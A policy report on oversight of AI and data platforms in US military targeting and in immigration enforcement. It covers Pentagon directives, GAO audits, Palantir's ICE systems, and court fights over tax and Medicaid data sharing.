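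The Pentagon last revised the directive in 2023. The 2012 version required testing to "ensure" that weapons minimise failures such as attacks on unintended targets, while the 2023 version requires it to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. The newer wording is more realistic, because no test can guarantee this, but the directive doesn't define how much confidence is sufficient.

President Trump ordered another revision on 5 June 2026 and gave the department until 3 September. Senator Ruben Gallego then asked Hegseth how the new version would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians near American bases (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

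### The AI memorandum and its replacement

Until June 2026, President Biden's 2024 National Security Memorandum 25 covered part of this gap. It applied to AI in national security systems, except autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Toh and Ayoub conclude that it seemed to cover software that identifies targets, but that other rules applied instead once the same software helped to strike them.

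The memorandum banned a few uses and required safeguards for others it called high-impact, such as classifying someone as a terrorist. For these uses, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system and train its users. But the agency's own chief AI officer could waive these requirements if they would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A command at war could make that case for almost any test that took analysts away from their work. Each waiver lasted a year, and the officer could renew it indefinitely.

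Agencies also had to keep an inventory of their high-impact uses, but did not have to show it to Congress or the public. The Pentagon's unclassified spending alone reportedly covered more than 800 AI projects in 2023. Toh and Ayoub argue that the secret inventory and the lack of an outside body to check compliance left agencies to regulate themselves.

Trump's order of 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), cancelled Biden's memorandum. It gave officials 90 days to write a new policy for AI in national security systems, with a classified annex, and 120 days to propose standard testing methods. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on. The Pentagon had raised the fear that a company could do this in its dispute with Anthropic.

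Readers disagree about whether the order loosens control. The Electronic Privacy Information Center says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it removes protections, but Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, counts it among signs of a more careful approach. The text supports both readings because it requires rigorous testing while directing agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers" to fast adoption. Biden's safeguards had generous waivers, but they gave inspectors a definite list to check against. Whether that list survives depends on the new policy, and some of the rules will be secret.

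### Auditors and Congress

GAO reported in October 2026 on how well the Pentagon was carrying out its own plan for responsible AI. As of April, 29 of the plan's 64 measures were still incomplete (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts, and a council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other tasks, including guidance on generative AI.

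Officials also said that weapons and other AI projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). GAO's examples included target-recognition technology. The division belongs to the Pentagon's AI office, which also took over MSS in 2026. The same office is therefore responsible for both spreading the platform and making sure people use AI responsibly.

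An earlier attempt relied on suppliers to describe their own systems. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys technology from start-ups and other commercial firms, asked its suppliers to complete worksheets on matters such as how they prevented tampering with a model. A review a year later found that contractors often left out basic details and that the department lacked the staff and tools to check the answers. The unit removed the guidelines from its website in 2025. Industry leaders want "more mature vendors" to certify their own software, according to Toh and Ayoub, who compare this to the aviation regulator's reliance on Boeing before two fatal crashes.

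Audits can have more effect when Congress makes funding conditional on fixing the problems they find. In April 2025 GAO found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide its CJADC2 effort and was not tracking progress towards specific goals. CSIS notes that the armed services were duplicating each other's work and that restrictive rules limited data sharing. The funding condition in the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the framework that GAO found missing. Because MSS is central to CJADC2, the condition gives Congress some influence over MSS, but the framework could measure progress without counting mistaken targets.

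Congress considered holding back half of NGC2's development funds until it had proof that the system worked, according to The Washington Times (2025). In 2026 a Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Toh and Ayoub doubt that Congress can oversee the military's use of AI well without more technical staff of its own, since lawmakers now depend heavily on industry experts.

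An inspector general can examine individual records more closely, as auditors did with Advana's access forms. A similar audit of MSS could select 100 strikes at random and compare the platform's logs with what the military later found on the ground.

### Reconstructing a mistaken strike

Suppose a detection model marks a lorry carrying steel pipes as a missile launcher. An analyst confirms the target, an officer picks an aircraft, and the strike kills the driver. An investigator would need at least the records below. Each is listed with its likely holder, based on how MSS and Foundry work.

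| Record | What it would help to establish | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Data version: the exact video frame, and the list of protected sites in use that day | Whether information was old or missing | The command and the agencies that supply its data |
| Category definition: what counts as a launcher, and the score a vehicle needs to get a box | Whether the rule admitted weak matches | The command or programme office; the supplier, if its engineers wrote the rule |
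| Model output: the model's version, its score and any other labels it considered | Whether the model made the error | The platform's logs; the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency or the model's developer |
| User action: who confirmed the target, when, and what else they opened | Whether anyone checked the label | The platform's audit log |
| Orders by radio or chat | Who approved the strike, and on what advice | The headquarters and the aircrew |

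Suppose a model mistook a lorry for a launcher and gave it a score of 0.74 out of 1. A month earlier, the system marked vehicles on the screen only if they scored at least 0.80, but someone had since lowered the threshold to 0.70 to avoid missing launchers. The analyst confirmed the target after nine seconds without opening the radar image. The model's error, the lower threshold and the analyst's haste all contributed to the resulting strike on the lorry.

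If the log shows only that the analyst confirmed a target at 14:03, investigators will probably blame the analyst. With full records, they could also ask who lowered the threshold and whether anyone tested the change. The lower setting might have been reasonable if it caught many real launchers, but somebody should have to defend it. On the NGC2 prototype that Chiulli described, even the analyst's click might not have been recorded.

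Some of this evidence may be unavailable to the investigator. A command that has installed a newer model can't rerun the old one on the same frame unless somebody kept a copy. A supplier may also treat the model's workings as a trade secret, so the investigator's access could depend on the data rights in the original contract. But a platform that keeps good logs could make a strike easier to reconstruct than it was when people moved detections by hand.

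Makonnen recommends in Small Wars Journal that users record who reviewed an output, who could override it and whether anyone disagreed. These records would not settle who is responsible. Toh and Ayoub point out that Directive 3000.09 does not specify how to divide blame among operators, commanders and companies, and that the Pentagon's procedure for investigating civilian deaths does not address AI's part in a decision. Trump's memorandum holds commanders accountable for protecting Americans' privacy and constitutional rights, but does not address responsibility for a mistaken strike abroad.

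### What a delay costs

Checks take time, and soldiers can die while they wait for working software. Army leaders say the greatest danger is "not moving fast enough" (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*). Soldiers who tried NGC2 in 2026 generally found its live location tracking useful (DefenseScoop, 2026). Knowing where friendly troops are can prevent friendly fire. MSS can also show civilians on the same map as the target, which could make a strike safer for those civilians.

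The value of a test depends on how long it takes and how likely it is to find a serious fault. Suppose enemy launchers hit a base every ten days, and new software would prevent half of those attacks. During a 60-day test, the base would suffer three attacks that the software could have stopped. Suppose a hidden fault in the software would cause one mistaken strike a week for six months before anyone noticed, or 26 in all. If the test would certainly find the fault, and each attack and each mistaken strike does equal harm, the test is worth the delay when the chance of such a fault is above 3 in 26, or about 12 per cent.

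If the fault were less harmful or the test longer, the commander might be right to go ahead. The military can also reduce the harm caused by waiting by testing the software with one unit while others use the old system, or by letting it display targets for a few weeks before anyone may strike them.

The argument that checks cause delay applies much less to records, because a platform can automatically save the model's version, its score and the user's actions without holding up a strike. Toh and Ayoub also want the Pentagon to publish unclassified summaries of how it uses AI and whether it has tested those uses. Officials could write these summaries after the software is in use.

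## Who checks domestic use: immigration, tax and health data

In January 2026 federal health officials sent Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) a file on millions of Medicaid enrollees, including some living in the country legally. A judge had allowed them to share much less. ICE then passed the file to Palantir, according to LAist's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026), an NPR report. Several laws limit what agencies may do with such records, but they differ widely in whom they protect and what those people can do about a violation.

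### Five sets of rules

The Privacy Act of 1974 covers federal records that an agency looks up by a person's name or another identifier, such as a Social Security number. The agency must publish a notice describing each system of records, and it needs the person's written consent to disclose a record unless an exception applies.

The exceptions are broad. An agency can share records with its own staff who need them for their work, or for "routine uses" that it has listed in its notice and that are compatible with the reason it collected the data. A law enforcement agency can get another agency's records if its head asks in writing and specifies what it needs. Agencies can also exempt law enforcement systems from parts of the act. DHS's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2021) announced a proposal to do this for the records that ICE staff use to "search, aggregate, and visualize large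 volumes of information".

In 1988 Congress added rules on computer matching, such as comparing a payroll list with a benefits list to find people who earn too much to qualify. An agency that runs a match needs a written agreement with the agency that supplies the other list, and it must normally verify the result and give the person a chance to respond before it stops a payment. These rules mainly cover matches that check eligibility for benefits or recover money, so they probably don't cover a search of benefit records for the address of someone ICE wants to deport.

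A 2002 law requires an agency to write a privacy impact assessment before it introduces a system that handles personal information about the public. ICE's own privacy staff write its assessments, and the Department of Homeland Security's chief privacy officer signs them, according to Federal Register (2021).

Tax records have stronger protection. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may disclose them only under exceptions that Congress wrote into the tax code, and an employee who wilfully breaks the rule can go to prison for up to five years.

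The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, the companion to its M-25-22 guidance on buying AI, requires agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses. For "high-impact" uses, they must also have safeguards that include testing, monitoring and a way to appeal.

| Rule | Who enforces it | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act | The agency, its inspector general and the courts | Ask to see or correct a record; sue over a wilful violation that caused financial loss |
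| Computer matching | A data integrity board in each agency | Contest a match before losing a benefit |
| Privacy assessments | The agency's privacy office | Read the assessment; courts have left little room to sue over a missing one |
| Tax confidentiality | The Treasury's tax inspector general, prosecutors and the courts | Sue for at least $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure |
| M-25-21 | The agency's chief AI officer and the budget office | Appeal to the agency, if it has set up a process |

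The Privacy Act generally protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents, so many of the people ICE is looking for cannot use it, but the tax law protects every taxpayer. States and organisations can also sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside a decision that an agency made unlawfully or without good reasons. The court cannot award damages in such a case, but it can stop a whole programme.

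### ICE's case files

ICE's Investigative Case Management system (ICM), which Palantir supplies, replaced case software dating from 1987. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for ICE Investigative Case Management* (2016) describes ICM as mainly supporting criminal investigations, such as those into smuggling and money laundering. Agents link people, vehicles, phone records and reports to a case and can search other federal databases from the same screen.

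The files cover victims, witnesses and informants as well as suspects. If agents find a phone book on someone they arrest, they can enter its names and numbers into the system, so a person can be recorded because an acquaintance was arrested. Audit logs record what every user does, and a case agent generally gets an alert when somebody else opens a record. But all users can see all records unless an agent restricts a sensitive case.

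In 2016 deportation officers managed only criminal prosecutions in ICE's Investigative Case Management system (ICM), although they could search it for help with civil immigration cases. In April 2025 ICE decided to build them a much larger system on top of ICM, called the Immigration Lifecycle Operating System, or ImmigrationOS. ICE's *Investigative Case Management* (2025), a procurement notice, lists three functions for the new system: choosing whom to arrest, tracking people who leave the country on their own, and managing each case from identification to removal.

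ICE cited urgency and added the work to its existing ICM order instead of holding a competition. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) gives the price as $30 million. ExecutiveGov reports that ICE paid for continued support that September, again naming Palantir as the only possible source. OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards $30M Immigration Lifecycle Operating System* puts this second award at $30 million too. Both awards appear to be changes to the 2022 immigration contract, so they should not be added to its $159 million ceiling.

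Homeland Security agents may also have used ICM to store dossiers on people who had watched ICE operations, according to a Wired report cited in McKay's *ICE Is Reportedly Putting ICE Observers, Protesters in a Palantir Database* (2026). The report stems from a proposed class action in Maine, which alleges that agents also drove past observers' homes to intimidate them. A separate suit, announced in July in EPIC's *Lawsuit Challenges Secret Government Policy* (2026), alleges a secret policy of collecting such information.

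The Privacy Act restricts records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, but makes an exception for authorised law enforcement. That exception might cover a file on someone who blocked an arrest, but seems less likely to cover a file on someone who only filmed from the pavement. The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

### An app that finds addresses

During the winter enforcement surge in Minneapolis, deportation officers got a Palantir app called ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement) on their phones. According to 404 Media's *ELITE*, the app shows potential targets on a map, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for the address. ICE uses it to find places where many potential targets may live. 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* reports that the address data come from the Department of Health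 and Human Services, among other agencies.

*ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that ICE never published the required privacy assessment for ELITE. One deportation officer told Loftus that new officers could open the app before their background checks were complete. This is a failure of management rather than software, because restricting access by role can't keep out unvetted people if the agency assigns them that role.

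The department's AI inventory classes ELITE as "presumed high-impact but determined not", which exempts it from the safeguards in M-25-21. Law enforcement uses are presumed high-impact, but an agency can decide otherwise if the output is not "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The department's reason, quoted in FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), is that ELITE's outputs "are limited to normalized address data".

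The entry in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* covers only part of the app, a language model that extracts addresses from documents such as warrants and criminal records. If the model reads "Apartment 4B" as "Apartment 48", officers may knock on the wrong door. When officers use the address to decide where to go, it is hard to argue that it isn't a principal basis for what they do. A privacy assessment should have covered the map, dossiers and scores built around the model.

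ELITE is one of many such exemptions. Tech Policy Press counts 238 AI uses in a later version of the inventory. The department classed 55 of them as high-impact and exempted 49 that it had presumed to be high-impact.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the safeguards or stop using high-impact systems. Homeland Security updated its inventory in July and filled in most of the missing information, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). But ICE relabelled a licence-plate tool in use since September 2025 as a pilot, and deleted its entries on safeguards. Limited pilots are exempt from the minimum requirements. ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which had rated people's likelihood of absconding from one to five since 2019. The inventory disclosed these changes but provides no way to reverse them.

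### The billion-dollar agreement

The federal procurement record shows that Homeland Security signed a department-wide blanket purchase agreement with Palantir on 12 February 2026. The agreement sets terms for future orders, much like the Army's enterprise agreement. It has a ceiling of $1 billion over five years, with nothing obligated at signing (FPDS, 2026). HigherGov later listed 10 per cent of the ceiling, about $100 million, as used.

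The record lists the purchase as both "full and open competition" and "only one source", with a single offer received. The first label probably comes from the underlying government-wide supply contract, which many companies can join. Govly's *DHS Blanket Purchase Agreement for Palantir Investigative Case Management System* (2026) summarises the department's justification for limiting the choice to Palantir, which was posted in May, three months after the agreement was signed. According to the summary, the department wanted unified search, links to biometric data and full ownership of its data.

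The agreement gives nobody new legal access to records. However, according to the 2016 assessment of ICM, ICE already gets records from other parts of the department, including Customs and Border Protection and the Coast Guard, under the Privacy Act exception for an agency's own staff. The main legal test inside Homeland Security is therefore whether an official needs the record for work. *New contract shows Palantir is working on a tech platform* (Mathews, 2025) reports that Palantir is also building a platform for Citizenship and Immigration Services. Common software across the department could make searches that the law already allows much easier.

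### Tax records and the order against "information silos"

On 20 March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove "information silos", with the stated purpose of finding waste and fraud. Agencies were to give designated federal officials access to all unclassified records, share more data with each other and obtain data from state programmes that receive federal money. They could do this only as far as the law allowed, so the order did not override the Privacy Act or the tax code.

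The IRS keeps its records in many old systems. In spring 2025 its engineers worked with Palantir on a single interface that would give approved users and programs access to all of them. It could help employees answer taxpayers' questions without searching several systems, and help auditors find inconsistent returns. It could also make records easier to share. Public information about the project is limited, and American Oversight (2026) sued in April for records on how the IRS and four other agencies use Palantir's systems.

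In June 2025 Democratic members of Congress, led by Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, wrote to Palantir about reports that it was helping to build a searchable, government-wide database of tax and other records. They warned that this would probably break the Privacy Act and tax law. Palantir denied that it was building a central database and said that its customers control their data. In April 2026 Wyden and other members wrote to ICE and Homeland Security, citing sworn testimony from ICE agents about their use of ELITE (Office of Rep. Dan Goldman, 2026).

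The main court fight over tax data concerned an agreement between two departments and did not depend on Palantir. In April 2025 the Treasury agreed to give ICE the addresses of people under criminal investigation. A federal judge in Washington declined to block the agreement in May. ICE then asked for about 1.28 million addresses and received about 47,000. In November another judge in the same court, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, suspended the sharing after finding that it probably broke the tax law. Appeals continued into 2026. The size of the request matters because the law allows this sharing only for people under investigation for particular crimes, and ICE was almost certainly not investigating more than a million people individually.

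In June 2025, the Supreme Court let staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, see Social Security records while a lawsuit over that access continued.

### The Medicaid file

More than 20 states sued over the sharing of Medicaid data, and in August 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked it. His *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part the PI* (2025) says the agencies had apparently dropped a long-standing policy without a reasoned process, and that using the data for immigration enforcement could seriously disrupt Medicaid.

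The agencies then published their reasons. In December Chhabria let them share basic details, such as addresses and dates of birth, about immigrants without lawful status in the states that had sued. The agencies therefore had to be able to identify those immigrants, but KFF, a health research organisation that Fortune (2026) quotes, had warned that the data might not let them.

Within weeks, the health agency had shared more data with ICE than the order allowed. One file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens, and the 7 January file covered millions of people. Chhabria paused the sharing in late May. The agency then sent ICE the larger file again by mistake. ICE deleted it, searched more widely the next day and found that half a dozen users still had copies from January. An ICE official told the court he could not promise that ICE had found every version.

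ICE had sent Palantir the data in a Microsoft Teams chat. Palantir says it purged the file on the government's instructions. When the states asked for evidence, officials cited the file's deletion from the chat. This is weak evidence because deleting a message does not remove copies already downloaded.

Chhabria warned in April that a government that could not be careful enough "can't use the information". According to Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*, he has also ordered the two sides to agree on what his injunction covers, because he was unsure how it applied to people who came to the country as children and have temporary protection from deportation. The states got the sharing paused, but a patient whose address reached ICE unlawfully would find it much harder to get any remedy, because financial loss is difficult to prove and a non-citizen may be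 unable to use the Privacy Act at all.

### Is there a central database?

The evidence largely supports the first of the two claims in Palantir's reply, that customers control their data. Government officials decided to send the Medicaid file to ICE, ICE decided to give it to Palantir, and Palantir says it deleted the file when told to. This control protects the agency, but it protects the people in the records only if the agency obeys the law. ICE also could not find all the copies of the Medicaid file, even though it controlled the file.

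The second claim, that Palantir is not building a central database, is correct if "central database" means a single store of everyone's records. No documented system holds all federal records about Americans. Two agencies can each run Foundry with separate data, staff and permissions, just as two companies can both use Excel without seeing each other's spreadsheets.

However, agencies can combine records without such a store. ELITE already draws addresses from several agencies. A common structure also lowers the cost of combining more records. With unrelated systems, matching two agencies' records on a million people might take two engineers 13 weeks at $4,000 a week each, or $104,000. If both agencies use the same platform and define "person" in the same way, one engineer might do it in a week for $4,000. An official who thought the match was worth $20,000 would go ahead only in the second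 case.

Matching records requires the same legal approval whether or not the systems holding them are compatible. Old, incompatible systems made matching expensive, so officials had to choose which matches were worth the trouble. This protected privacy, though it was never meant to. Without that expense, the protection depends on whoever approves the match.

A shared platform could also protect people better than the old methods. If the health agency had let ICE search only the permitted fields and had logged each search, nobody would have needed to send a file on millions of people through a chat. Palantir's software supports both controls. To check how agencies use these controls, an outsider would need a list of the connections between agencies, the legal basis for each, and a sample of the searches. An inspector general could review all three without publishing anyone's records.

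### Fraud detection and mistakes

The case for joining records is strongest where the government pays out money. Agencies reported about $162 billion in improper payments in fiscal 2024, a figure that includes honest errors and missing paperwork as well as fraud. Comparing records can catch a payment to someone who has died or who claims the same benefit in two states. It can also spare people from giving the same information to several offices. The Department of Agriculture has a $300 million agreement with Palantir. Chowdhry (2026) writes in *Palantir* that the agreement is meant to protect farm programmes from fraud and deliver services to farmers faster, but it is too early to know the results.

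Even a fairly accurate matching rule can make many mistakes when the group it is meant to find is a small share of the people checked. Suppose a health programme has a million members, of whom 20,000 lack lawful status. A rule that finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one per cent of everyone else would flag 18,000 people correctly and 9,800 wrongly.

| | Members | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Without lawful status | 20,000 | 18,000 |
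| With lawful status | 980,000 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 27,800 |

The 9,800 people flagged by mistake would make up more than a third of everyone flagged. If the agency were looking for overpayments, it would send them a letter, and they could reply with proof before losing anything. If it were looking for people to deport, some of them might first learn of the mistake when officers came to their door.

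Using data for a second purpose can also undermine the purpose it was collected for. Parents who fear that a Medicaid form will lead ICE to their home may not enrol a child who is entitled to care. The programme's records then become less complete for everyone who relies on them, including officials looking for fraud.

Congress could reduce mistakes by extending part of the computer-matching rules to immigration enforcement. ICE would have good reason to oppose advance notice, which would let people avoid arrest. But an officer can check a flagged person's status against a second, current record without warning anyone.
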